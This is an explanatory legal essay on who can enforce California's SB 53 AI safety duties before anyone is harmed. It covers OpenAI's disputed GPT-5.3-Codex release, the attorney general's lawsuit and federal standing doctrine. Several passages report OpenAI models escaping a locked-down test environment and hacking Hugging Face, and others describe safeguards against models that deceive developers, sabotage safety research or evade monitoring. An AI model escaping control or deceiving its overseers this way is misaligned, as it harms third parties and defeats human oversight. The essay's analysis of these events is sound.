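# Who can enforce AI safety duties when nobody has yet been injured

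## What does it mean to break an AI safety duty when no one has been hurt?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places safety duties on frontier developers, the companies that train AI models using computing power above a legal threshold (10^26 operations in most US statutes). Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework, a document describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risk from their models. A company can break that law without hurting anyone. In February 2026, an AI watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken it by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required.

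OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two danger levels, High and Critical, in fields such as cybersecurity, and attaches safeguards to each. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI launched as High in cybersecurity. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model on February 5, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence of High capability. But the model had passed OpenAI's thresholds on all three cyber evaluations, which covered professional hacking puzzles, known flaws in real web applications and attacks on a simulated network. Because OpenAI could not rule out High capability, it treated the model as High and wrote that this activated the associated safeguards.

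Some of those safeguards were in place. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI withheld full API access, which would have let customers automate the model at scale, and limited the riskier cybersecurity uses to vetted professionals. These measures guard against people who misuse the model. The Midas Project's complaint was about misalignment safeguards, which guard against the model itself acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the group saw no sign that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place before the release.

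OpenAI answered that its framework did not require the extra protections for GPT-5.3-Codex. On its reading, they apply only where High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods, which the model had not shown. OpenAI put this reading in the system card, conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and said the card clarified what the company had meant all along.

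Critics disputed both parts of OpenAI's answer. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that had sponsored SB 53, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any doubt before releasing the model. OpenAI relied on proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts to assess autonomy, which it admitted it has no definitive way to measure. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

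OpenAI's position looks weakest on timing. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI said that it had explained what its framework already meant, not that it had changed it. If a court disagreed with that reading, the company would have broken the framework as written. Good faith might not protect OpenAI either, because the bill exempts reasonable, good-faith statements from its ban on misleading claims about safety but includes no such exemption from the duty to comply with the framework.

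Only California's attorney general could have tested this, because no one else can sue for penalties under SB 53. A representative told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not comment on investigations, even to confirm or deny that one existed.

### The dispute since February

Public reporting shows no enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex as of mid-November 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased system, had broken out of a locked-down test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, reported that the models had apparently worked on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now that long-range autonomy was no longer in doubt.

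This does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier, but OpenAI's February defense is much harder to make for the newer models. OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity, and if the model also had long-range autonomy, even OpenAI's version of the rule called for misalignment safeguards. The remaining question would be whether the company had them.

OpenAI chose what to write in its Preparedness Framework, but California's SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework once it has written one. In the same article, Nolan described the framework as a voluntary commitment rather than a legal requirement, which is at best half right in California.

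It is now less clear which document counts as the framework, because in May 2026 OpenAI published a second one, the Frontier Governance Framework. Under it, the company rates each new model from one to three in four categories and sets safeguards according to the ratings. The categories are cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. By September the Midas Project was alleging at least three breaches of SB 53 that year, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), a Romanian account of a Fortune report. The group could find no published ratings for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI denied any breach. It had assessed these models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and it described the newer document as an explanation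 of how its practices line up with regulation. The Midas Project objected that the Preparedness Framework contains no separate assessment of loss of control, the risk that the July attack had illustrated. It is still an open question which of the two documents the law binds OpenAI to.

On November 16, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies, which is close to what the Midas Project had been saying since February. The caption cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major lab has identified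 (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court had ruled on the claims when IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) appeared. The suit followed a break-in at another company, so it is a poor guide to whether the state would act on a violation of a company's safety framework alone.

### Duties of conduct and liability for damage

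SB 53 imposes duties of conduct, which a developer breaches as soon as it fails to do what the law requires. To win a penalty, the state must prove that failure, but it does not have to prove that anyone was hurt. The strength of the February allegation therefore does not depend on whether GPT-5.3-Codex harmed anyone. A large frontier developer must follow its framework, publish a transparency report with each new model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally. It must also report certain incidents within 15 days of discovering them, and it may not make materially misleading statements about its compliance.

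Most lawsuits against AI companies over safety begin after someone has been hurt. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide, are suing OpenAI for negligence, wrongful death and defective design, according to MLex's *Artificial Intelligence* case file. The plaintiff in *Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026), filed in June, also claims negligence and wrongful death. In both cases, the plaintiffs must connect the death to something OpenAI did.

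In an ordinary negligence claim, the plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, and that the breach caused the plaintiff a loss. If a Californian had sued OpenAI for negligence in February 2026 over the missing misalignment safeguards, she might have established a duty and, with the right documents, perhaps a breach, but she could not have shown a loss. Negligence law exists largely to compensate injured people by putting them back where they were, so when nobody has lost anything, there is no sum to award. In federal court, her claim would probably have failed even earlier because she had no concrete injury. Similarly, a police officer can fine a driver for running a red light on an empty road, but a pedestrian three streets away has no grounds to sue.

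Liability for damage gives a company a reason to prevent accidents, but that reason weakens as the possible accident grows. SB 53 addresses the risk of single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property. The largest of these could cause more damage than a developer can pay for, and liability gives it no reason to prevent harm beyond that amount. Compensation also does little for people who are killed. These are the main reasons for wanting a duty that somebody can enforce before anyone is hurt.

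A fair objection to conduct duties is that they can punish a technical lapse that put no one at risk and miss a dangerous practice that the written rules don't cover. SB 53 is quite prone to the second problem. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), called the bill "very light-touch" and noted that it prescribes no particular standards for what developers disclose. Johnston likewise told Nolan that the law requires little: adopt a safety plan of your choice, be honest about it, change it when you need to, and don't violate it. A precise framework makes a breach easy to prove, so a developer's lawyers, having watched the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex, might well advise the company to write a vaguer one.

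California's conduct duties still depend partly on harm. The duty to report covers four kinds of "critical safety incident", and three of them require actual harm: unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work) that results in death or bodily injury, loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth kind, which doesn't require harm, covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Lawmakers narrowed some of the categories to actual harm in response to the bill's opponents, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

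The Hugging Face case shows this effect. Agents escaped OpenAI's control and attacked another company, but the incident does not fit the category for loss of control because no death or bodily injury was reported. OpenAI's duty to report it under SB 53 seems to depend on whether the agents also deceived OpenAI in the way the law specifies. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI asked the state in August to tighten the law by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information, which is broadly what had happened in July.

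### Who might enforce such a duty

Pre-harm enforcement is legal action over a breach that has not yet injured anyone. In principle, three kinds of enforcer could take it. Private persons, including advocacy groups and employees, could sue in their own names. Attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the states, could sue on behalf of the public. Agencies, government bodies with a continuing mandate over an industry or a type of conduct, could investigate developers and in some systems fine them directly, as the European Union's AI Office may.

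A private person can usually sue over a breach of a statute only if the statute grants a private right of action. SB 53 grants that right to certain employees. A worker responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents can sue if the developer retaliates against her for reporting a danger. The California Legislature gave no one a similar right to enforce the safety duties themselves, so the Midas Project could publish its allegation but could not sue for SB 53's penalties. Looking for a way around this, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in a San Francisco court on November 12, 2026, and they too relied on the Unfair Competition Law (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026).

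The usual remedy for a breach of a conduct duty is a civil penalty, a sum owed to the government for breaking a law, whether or not anyone was harmed. SB 53 caps it at $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. For a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The act does not define what counts as one violation, and the total penalty may depend heavily on how violations are counted. It would stay trivial for companies of this size if each model released without a required safeguard were one violation, but would grow quickly if each day were. The same problem arises under the Unfair Competition Law, where Bonta is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation proven.

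A state enforcer can also lose its authority if federal law displaces, or preempts, the state law it enforces. SB 53 provides that it does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. (The act itself displaces recent city and county rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers.) In December 2025, Bonta and 23 other attorneys general wrote to the Federal Communications Commission to oppose its inquiry into preemption, after it had suggested that it might use its regulatory authority against state AI laws (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025).

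To be of much use before anyone is injured, an enforcer needs legal authority to act at that stage, capacity, and expertise. Legal authority is the most basic requirement, and the attorney general had it while the Midas Project did not. A good lawyer can work out what "in conjunction with" means, but deciding whether GPT-5.3-Codex was capable of long-range autonomy takes people who can evaluate models, and even OpenAI, with all its staff, had to rely on proxies.

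The last test is whether the enforcer is independent of both the developers and politicians who would like a case to start or stop. That independence is hard to maintain in California. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that the state drew $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. It also cites budget projections in which this money helps turn a state deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued OpenAI anyway, but one lawsuit after a very public hack is weak evidence of how the state would treat a quieter breach.

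## Why can a private person rarely sue in federal court over a risk alone?

If Bonta ignored a quiet breach, someone worried about the model might want to sue. SB 53 gives her no right to do so. Congress could create that right in a federal law, but she would still need standing under Article III of the Constitution, which requires an injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy. Article III limits federal courts to "Cases" and "Controversies" but defines neither word, so judges have made almost all the rules on standing.

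The leading decision is the Supreme Court's *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). Under the Endangered Species Act, federal agencies must consult the government's wildlife officials before they fund a project that could threaten a protected species. In 1986 the government limited this duty to projects in the United States and on the high seas, and conservation groups sued. To show that the change hurt someone, they relied on two members. Joyce Kelly had visited the Nile crocodile's habitat in Egypt and hoped to go back to see one. Amy Skilbred hoped to return to Sri Lanka to see elephants and leopards near a development project with American funding. At a deposition, Skilbred said she didn't know when she would go, and mentioned Sri Lanka's civil war.

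Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion set out three elements of standing. The plaintiff must have an injury in fact that is concrete, particularized (it affects her personally) and actual or imminent rather than hypothetical. The injury must be traceable to what the defendant did, not to the independent choices of someone outside the case. A ruling in her favor must also be likely to redress the injury. She has the burden of proof on all three. General allegations may be enough when she files the suit, but later she needs evidence.

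Kelly and Skilbred lacked standing because they did not show that they would be harmed soon. Their intention to return "some day" was not enough, although even a purely aesthetic wish to see an animal can support standing. Four of the justices also doubted that winning would help them, because the agencies that funded the projects were not parties to the case and the American aid agency had supplied less than 10 percent of the money for the project in Sri Lanka.

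The groups also relied on the Endangered Species Act's provision letting "any person" sue over a violation. The appeals court had read this as giving everyone a right to have the government follow the consultation procedure, but Scalia, writing for the Court, rejected that reading. A plaintiff who claims only the interest that every citizen has in seeing the law obeyed has a generalized grievance, and Congress cannot turn it into an injury by calling it an individual right. In Scalia's view, that would transfer to the courts the President's duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed. A federal version of SB 53 that let any person sue over a breached safety framework would face the same objection.

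A danger that many people share can still support a lawsuit. Scalia treated mass fraud cases differently because each of the many victims has a concrete injury, and Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote separately that the number of victims does not matter as long as the plaintiff is one of them. Kennedy also thought that Congress may "define injuries and articulate chains of causation" that create a case where none existed before, provided it identifies the injury and connects it to the people who may sue. Justice David Souter joined Kennedy's opinion, and Scalia needed both their votes for a majority. Anyone drafting a federal AI law with private enforcement would want to follow Kennedy's advice, though it is somewhat less useful now than it was then.

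### How likely a future harm must be

Almost any claim about an unsafe model concerns future injury, so whether a plaintiff can sue depends heavily on what counts as imminent. Scalia conceded that imminence is "a somewhat elastic concept". The Supreme Court read it strictly in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), in which lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they expected the government to intercept their communications with people abroad. The Court held, by five votes to four, that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending" and that a possible future injury is not enough. The majority counted five things that would all have to happen first, from the government's decision to target the plaintiffs' contacts to its capture of a conversation that included a plaintiff. If each of five steps has a 50 percent chance once the previous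 one has happened, the chance of all five is only about 3 percent.

The *Clapper* plaintiffs had also paid for measures to keep their conversations confidential. According to Willamette Law Online's *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), choosing to spend money to guard against a possible injury does not create standing either. A hospital that buys extra security because a new model is good at hacking could not sue the developer over the expense unless the attack it feared was itself likely enough to give it standing.

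The majority also acknowledged in a footnote that the Court had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm. SCOTUSblog's *Susan B. Anthony List, Clapper footnote 5* describes the confusion that followed over whether this more lenient test had survived. The Court appeared to treat it as valid in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), where Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for a unanimous Court that a future injury may suffice if it is "certainly impending" or if there is a "substantial risk" that it will occur. The Court has never set a numerical threshold for a "substantial" risk.

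The plaintiffs in *Driehaus* feared an Ohio law that arguably prohibited campaign statements they planned to make, and one of them had already faced a complaint under it, according to SCOTUSblog's *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus*. People in that position can establish standing much more easily. Under *Lujan*, there is ordinarily little question that a plaintiff has an injury when the government acts on her directly, but standing is "substantially more difficult" to establish when she objects to how the government regulates somebody else.

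Two of the Court's 2026 decisions fit that pattern. In April, the Court let a religious nonprofit challenge a New Jersey subpoena for donor information because the demand was already injuring its freedom of association, as Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026) explains. The Court also ruled 6-3 that states had no standing to challenge parts of President Trump's mail-ballot rules that bound only the executive branch, according to CyberScoop's *SCOTUS tosses one of two injunctions against Trump USPS mail-in ballot rules*. A developer that objects to an AI safety law can therefore probably sue in federal court before the state has fined it, while the people its model might endanger probably can't sue before they are injured.

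### Why 6,332 people lost in TransUnion

Congress gave a specific group of people the right to sue in the Fair Credit Reporting Act, but most of those who sued in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) still failed. Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car, and the dealer turned him away after a credit check flagged him as a possible match for someone on a Treasury Department list of criminals. TransUnion, the credit agency, had compared only first and last names. Ramirez sued for himself and 8,184 others whose files carried similar alerts. The Congressional Research Service's *Privacy Law and Private Rights of Action* (2021) explains that the outcome depended on whether TransUnion had sent the alerts to prospective creditors. It had done so for 1,853 class members. The claims of the other 6,332 failed because no lender had seen the misleading alerts in their files.

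The appeals court had found standing for everyone because all had faced a material risk of harm. The Supreme Court reversed, 5-4. Justice Brett Kavanaugh relied on *Spokeo, Inc. v. Robins* (2016), which held that a "bare procedural violation" of a statute is not a concrete injury. An intangible harm can be concrete if it closely resembles one that English or American courts have traditionally let people sue over. Telling a lender that a customer may be a criminal resembles defamation, so the 1,853 had standing. The rest did not, because defamation requires that somebody else hear the false statement, and nobody had heard it about them.

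Kavanaugh illustrated the rule with a factory that pollutes land in Maine. The landowner can sue, but a plaintiff in Hawaii cannot, even if Congress has given her the same right to sue and the same damages. As JD Supra recounts, this is because the violation did not harm her personally. Kennedy's suggestion that Congress could define new injuries survives only in a weaker form. Congress can let people sue over a real harm, but judges will decide for themselves whether the harm is real.

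The credit statute required TransUnion to follow reasonable procedures to keep its files accurate. SB 53 requires something quite similar of a developer that has promised to test a model or add a safeguard. *Grokking the Supreme Court's TransUnion Decision*, on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that the Court gave no weight to the mere failure to follow such procedures and looked instead at what TransUnion had done with the reports. On that reasoning, if GPT-5.3-Codex lacked safeguards, as the Midas Project said, that would not count as an injury until the model harmed someone.

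Class members also complained that TransUnion had sent them their own information in the wrong format. Only Ramirez had standing for that, and SCOTUSblog reported Kavanaugh's reason: the others had not shown that they had even opened the envelopes. (Courts still disagree about people whom a defendant denies information that the law entitles them to.)

The 6,332 class members argued that the risk itself was enough to sue over, because TransUnion might have sent out their alerts at any time. Kavanaugh answered with the example of a woman who drives home a quarter of a mile ahead of a reckless driver. He puts her in danger, but she has nothing to sue over if she gets home safely. Damages compensate for something that has already happened, and by the time of the trial, the risk to these class members had passed without injuring them.

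An injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, is meant to prevent an injury that has not happened yet. If the driver were still behind her and likely to hit her, a court order could still protect her. A material risk may therefore support a suit for an injunction when it cannot support one for money, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Lessons for a Federal Private Right of Action in US Privacy Law* points out. A plaintiff has to show standing for each remedy she wants. According to Jenner & Block's *Supreme Court Limits Article III Standing for Class Action Plaintiffs*, exposure to a risk can still lead to damages if the risk materializes or the exposure causes some separate concrete harm. The risk must be real in either kind of suit. The 6,332 had not proved a sufficient likelihood that TransUnion would send out their files, according to Taft's *"No Concrete Harm, No Standing"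 To Sue in Federal Court*.

Losing damages probably matters a good deal in practice, even when the plaintiff's aim is an injunction making a developer add a missing safeguard. Statutory damages, multiplied by thousands of class members, pay lawyers to take such cases. Without them, private enforcement depends on charities and on people with money to spare.

Thomas dissented, joined by the three liberal justices. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Limits Consumer Suits in Win for TransUnion* quotes his view that TransUnion's misconduct was "exactly the sort of thing that has long merited legal redress". Justice Elena Kagan objected that the Court had never before held that the Constitution barred a specific class of plaintiffs from suing when Congress had allowed them to. She had a point, because in *Lujan* Scalia had insisted on a concrete injury "in suits against the Government, at least", and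 his argument about the President's duties has less force when one private party sues another. But the Court had already required a concrete injury in a suit against a private company in *Spokeo*, and *TransUnion* built on that decision, so anyone suing a frontier developer in federal court would have to show one too.

### Small probabilities and large groups

An organization can sue for its members if at least one of them would have standing. A large organization can therefore argue that even a tiny risk to each member makes it very likely that at least one will be hurt. This argument worked in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), decided by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many of the challenges to federal regulations. The NRDC, an environmental group, objected to an EPA rule that allowed new production of methyl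 bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The group's expert expected the 16.8 million pounds in question to cause more than 10 deaths and more than 2,000 cases of nonfatal skin cancer.

The court first dismissed the case because the yearly risk to any one member was trivial. Then the EPA's own expert explained that it made more sense to look at risk over a lifetime. A person's lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer from the rule was 1 in 200,000 by the industry's estimate and 1 in 129,000 by the EPA's. The NRDC had nearly half a million members, so the judges inferred that two to four of them would develop cancer, and they found standing. (The group then lost on the merits.)

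The chance that at least one member is injured depends on whether the members' risks are independent. If 500,000 members each face an independent risk of 1 in 200,000, the expected number of injuries is 500,000 ÷ 200,000 = 2.5. The chance that nobody is injured is (1 − 1/200,000)^500,000, or about 8 percent, so the chance of at least one injury is about 92 percent. If the risk instead comes from a single catastrophe that hits every member or none, the chance of at least one injury is only 1 in 200,000.

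| | Separate injuries | One shared catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to each member | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Expected injuries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Chance of at least one injury | about 92% | 1 in 200,000 |

The expected harm is the same in both columns, but in the second, having many members does not raise the probability that the group must prove. Some AI harms, such as fraud against individual consumers, belong in the first column. The catastrophes SB 53 addresses look more like the second.

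Even if a catastrophe were certain to happen, a private person or group might not be able to sue in federal court beforehand. If a model were sure to cause an attack with 50 victims, roughly SB 53's threshold, scattered at random among about 340 million Americans, the chance that a group with 500,000 members included any of them would be about 7 percent.

It isn't clear whether the methyl bromide decision rested on the risk to each individual or on the number of cancers expected in the group. The judges wrote that the individual risk was sufficient, then immediately mentioned the two to four cancers, and they declined to decide whether a quantitative approach was appropriate at all. If individual risk is what counts, a plaintiff has a much stronger case over a shared catastrophe, because a 1 percent chance of a disaster that kills everyone in the group exposes each member to 2,000 times the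 risk that was enough in 2006. If the group must show that an injury to some member is probable, a 1 percent chance is too low.

Later decisions weaken the optimistic reading. In *Public Citizen v. NHTSA*, a consumer group argued that a weak federal rule on tire-pressure monitors would lead to more crashes. Kavanaugh, then a judge on the D.C. Circuit, wrote in 2007 that the group had to show both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm after that increase. He asked for more evidence, and in 2008 the court found the group's statistics inadequate and dismissed the case. The second requirement is hard to meet for rare catastrophes, because a missing safeguard could multiply a tiny risk by a hundred and still leave the probability of harm small.

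In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the Supreme Court rejected environmental groups' challenge to rules for managing national forests. One member had shown an injury from a particular logging project, but the parties had settled that part of the dispute. Justice Scalia's majority opinion required the groups to identify a member who would suffer harm. The dissenters thought it obvious that somebody among the groups' hundreds of thousands of members would visit another affected forest, but the majority refused to rely on that probability.

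*Summers* does not clearly overrule the methyl bromide decision. The forest groups could not say which members would go near the logging, whereas ozone loss exposed every NRDC member and nobody could predict who would fall ill. An AI catastrophe could resemble the ozone case in this respect. But a plaintiff would be relying on a 20-year-old appeals court ruling, and the Supreme Court has since become stricter about standing.

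### A lawsuit over an unsafe model

Suppose Congress enacted SB 53 as federal law and let any resident sue to enforce it. A developer then releases a model without a safeguard that its own framework requires, and a woman in Ohio asks a federal court to order the model offline until the developer adds the safeguard.

She can describe a concrete injury, since the harms she fears include death, but she will struggle to show that it is imminent. In the methyl bromide case, both sides relied on a quantitative model built by the EPA's expert and argued about whether the risk was 1 in 200,000 or 1 in 129,000. Nobody has a comparable way to estimate the probability of death in Ohio from a missing misalignment safeguard. She can also count only the risk that the breach adds, not the total risk from the AI model. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 without the safeguard and 1 in 20,000 with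 it, the breach adds a risk of 1 in 20,000.

Whether she can show causation depends largely on the kind of accident she fears. If she fears that criminals will use the model to attack a power grid, the developer will argue that her injury would result from their independent choices. A misalignment case is easier for her because the harm doesn't depend on a criminal's choices. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were OpenAI's own systems, running in its own test.

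The plaintiff would also have trouble showing that a court order would reduce her risk. The court could order the developer to comply with its framework, but SB 53 lets a developer change its framework, and a federal copy would presumably do the same, so the developer could obey the order by deleting the promise. If rival companies sell equally dangerous models, taking one company's model offline may barely change her risk. *Lujan* raised the same problem, because the aid agency provided only a 10 percent share of the funding.

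The developer will also call her complaint a generalized grievance. That objection is right if she argues only that companies ought to follow their safety frameworks, but weaker if she argues that the model might kill her, even though it might kill everyone else too. Still, a judge who doubts the probability will be tempted to treat her claim of personal danger as a general complaint that companies should follow their frameworks.

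An advocacy group would not have a much better chance if it sued in its own name. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors and medical associations opposed to abortion challenged the government's decision to relax the rules on an abortion drug. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that they lacked standing. The associations had spent money on studies and on public advocacy against the drug, but the Court held that such spending does not give an organization standing. Lower courts have applied the decision widely. 600 Camp's *Organizational Injury Standing* (2026) reports that the full Fifth Circuit relied heavily on it in April 2026 when denying standing to two nonprofit legal-services organizations that had challenged a Texas immigration law. The hours the Midas Project spends reading system cards would not count as an injury either.

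A group's expertise would not help either. On August 31, five Supreme Court justices allowed construction of President Trump's White House ballroom to continue because the preservation group that had sued probably lacked standing (*National Park Service v. National Trust for Historic Preservation*, 2026). The group relied on Alison Hoagland, an architectural historian who visits the neighborhood about once a month. The majority classed her injury as mere distaste and held that neither strong interest nor special knowledge makes a difference. Chief Justice John Roberts, dissenting with the three liberal justices, objected that wanting to look at a crocodile now counts but wanting to look at the White House does not. Dorf on Law's *Standing Doctrine in Environmental Cases Was Always Too Strict* (2026) agrees with him that the majority misapplied *Lujan*.

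The ballroom ruling is only a prediction about who will win, made on an emergency application. It also concerns offense at how something looks, which is different from fear for one's life. Still, an AI researcher alarmed by a release is unlikely to sway this majority with her credentials, even if she knows much more about the release than the judge does.

### The best plaintiff available

A good lawyer would look for a plaintiff at greater risk than the woman in Ohio. Hugging Face is the obvious candidate, because OpenAI's agents have already broken into its systems. It could point to an identified target, a known method of attack and a short chain of causation, and it could ask for an injunction requiring safeguards to prevent another attack. OpenAI's own classification of its models as High in cybersecurity would help prove that the danger is real.

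Its lawyer could also argue that "substantial" should depend on what is at stake. The NRDC proposed a version of this in 2006, arguing that any "scientifically demonstrable increase in the threat of death or serious illness" should be enough. The D.C. Circuit left the question open and cited conflicting decisions from other appeals courts. The argument has strong intuitive appeal, because it would be odd for a court to hear a case about a 1 in 200,000 risk of treatable skin cancer but refuse one about a larger risk of mass death because the deaths would all happen at once.

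In *Lujan*, Scalia also accepted that a person living next to a proposed dam site can demand the environmental study the law requires, even if the study might not stop the dam and construction will take years. The safety assessments in a developer's framework are arguably similar procedures. If Congress required them to protect specific people, such as the operators of systems that a model can reach, those people might not have to prove that an assessment would have changed the outcome. They would still need a concrete interest under threat, as the dam's neighbor has.

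One argument for barring these suits is that courts can't reliably assess the risk. The D.C. Circuit warned that if speculative increases in risk were enough, any hypothetical injury could be "dressed up" as an increased risk of a future one, and the requirement that an injury be imminent would mean nothing. AI experts' estimates of the chance of a catastrophe differ by factors of a thousand or more, and a judge has no good way to choose between them. The other argument is that elected officials should decide. Scalia would say that when a danger threatens everyone equally, everyone can vote about it, and Congress and the President can weigh it against the technology's benefits in a way that a court hearing one plaintiff cannot.

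The point about evidence seems right for now, and it would probably defeat the Ohio woman's suit. The second point is less convincing when Congress has already weighed the danger, passed a law and asked private people to help enforce it. But *TransUnion* suggests that the current Court would accept the point even then.

Hugging Face has a realistic chance in federal court. It can seek damages for its losses from the July attack because that harm has already happened. To get an injunction, it would have to show that another attack is likely, because past exposure to illegal conduct does not by itself prove a present threat. OpenAI would respond that it has tightened its controls. If Hugging Face had sued over GPT-5.3-Codex in February, before the attack, the suit would almost certainly have failed, because it was then one of many companies with websites that had reason to worry.

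## Could citizen suits modeled on environmental law work for AI?

Environmental groups face the same standing rules, yet for decades they have won cases against polluters in federal court through citizen suits, in which a private person enforces a public regulatory duty. Every federal environmental statute except the pesticide act allows these suits, according to Shea and Davis (2018), two lawyers who want them reformed. The citizen-suit provision of the Clean Water Act of 1972 is the usual template, and Congress could copy most of it into an AI law.

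The act lets "any citizen" sue a person who is "alleged to be in violation" of a pollution limit. It defines a citizen as someone with an interest that the violation affects or may affect, so in practice she still needs standing. Before suing, she must notify the Environmental Protection Agency, the state and the alleged violator, and then wait 60 days (*Citizen Suits*). This gives the company time to comply and the government time to bring its own case. A few kinds of violation, including some toxic discharges, are exempt from the wait. If the EPA or the state has already sued and is diligently pursuing the case, she can't start another, but *Citizen suit enforcement*, a chapter in a treatise on water pollution law, notes that she may join a government suit in federal court.

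If the plaintiff wins, the court can order the polluter to stop and impose a civil penalty. For violations after January 2009, the maximum was $37,500 per violation, according to the California Water Boards, and it has risen since. The act counts each day as a separate violation, so breaking one limit for a year could cost the polluter $13.7 million at that rate. The whole penalty goes to the U.S. Treasury. The plaintiff gets no damages under the act, but the court may order the polluter to pay her lawyers and expert witnesses.

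These suits are also unusually easy to prove. Coplan's *Citizen Litigants Citizen Regulators* lists ease of proof and the permit system's monitoring and reporting rules among the features that favor them. A factory's permit sets numerical limits, and the factory has to measure its own discharges and report the results. A plaintiff can often win by comparing the reported discharges with the limits.

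### How often people sue, and what they get

Between 1998 and 2003, people sent about 550 notices of intent to sue a year under federal environmental laws, compared with fewer than 100 a year around 1980. Many notices never lead to a lawsuit. Adelman and Reilly-Diakun (2021) studied 16 years of environmental citizen suits and found that only 18 percent were against private entities, the group that would include AI developers. Challenges to major government policies dominated the rest.

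Private enforcement is also uneven. Adelman and Glicksman (2020) found that groups overwhelmingly sue where public concern about the environment is already highest. Their data cover the Endangered Species Act and the law requiring environmental reviews of federal projects, so the pattern may differ for suits against polluters. But AI watchdogs would probably also concentrate on the companies and releases that already get the most public attention.

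The effects of these suits are harder to determine. A critical article in the National Law Review reports more than 150 federal consent judgments since 2010 from suits by a fairly small number of environmental organizations, with tens of millions of dollars in payments and legal fees. Many other disputes end in confidential settlements before anyone files a complaint. These figures don't measure whether the water got cleaner, so the best evidence of that comes from individual cases.

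### Why the neighbors won in Laidlaw

Laidlaw ran a hazardous-waste incinerator in South Carolina that discharged treated water into the North Tyger River. The Los Angeles Times (2000) reported that a federal judge found Laidlaw had exceeded the mercury limit in its permit 489 times and had broken monitoring and reporting rules hundreds more times. According to SCELP, the South Carolina nonprofit that represented the environmental groups, state records showed years of violations with no response from the state regulator.

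When the groups sent their 60-day notice in 1992, Laidlaw asked the state to sue it. The company's lawyer drafted the state's complaint and paid the filing fee. Just before the groups could sue, the state settled for $100,000 and a promise to make "every effort" to comply. The groups sued anyway. According to CP&DR, a California planning publication, the judge allowed the suit because he did not think the state had prosecuted diligently. He imposed a penalty of $405,800, less than half the $1 million or more that Laidlaw had saved by violating its permit.

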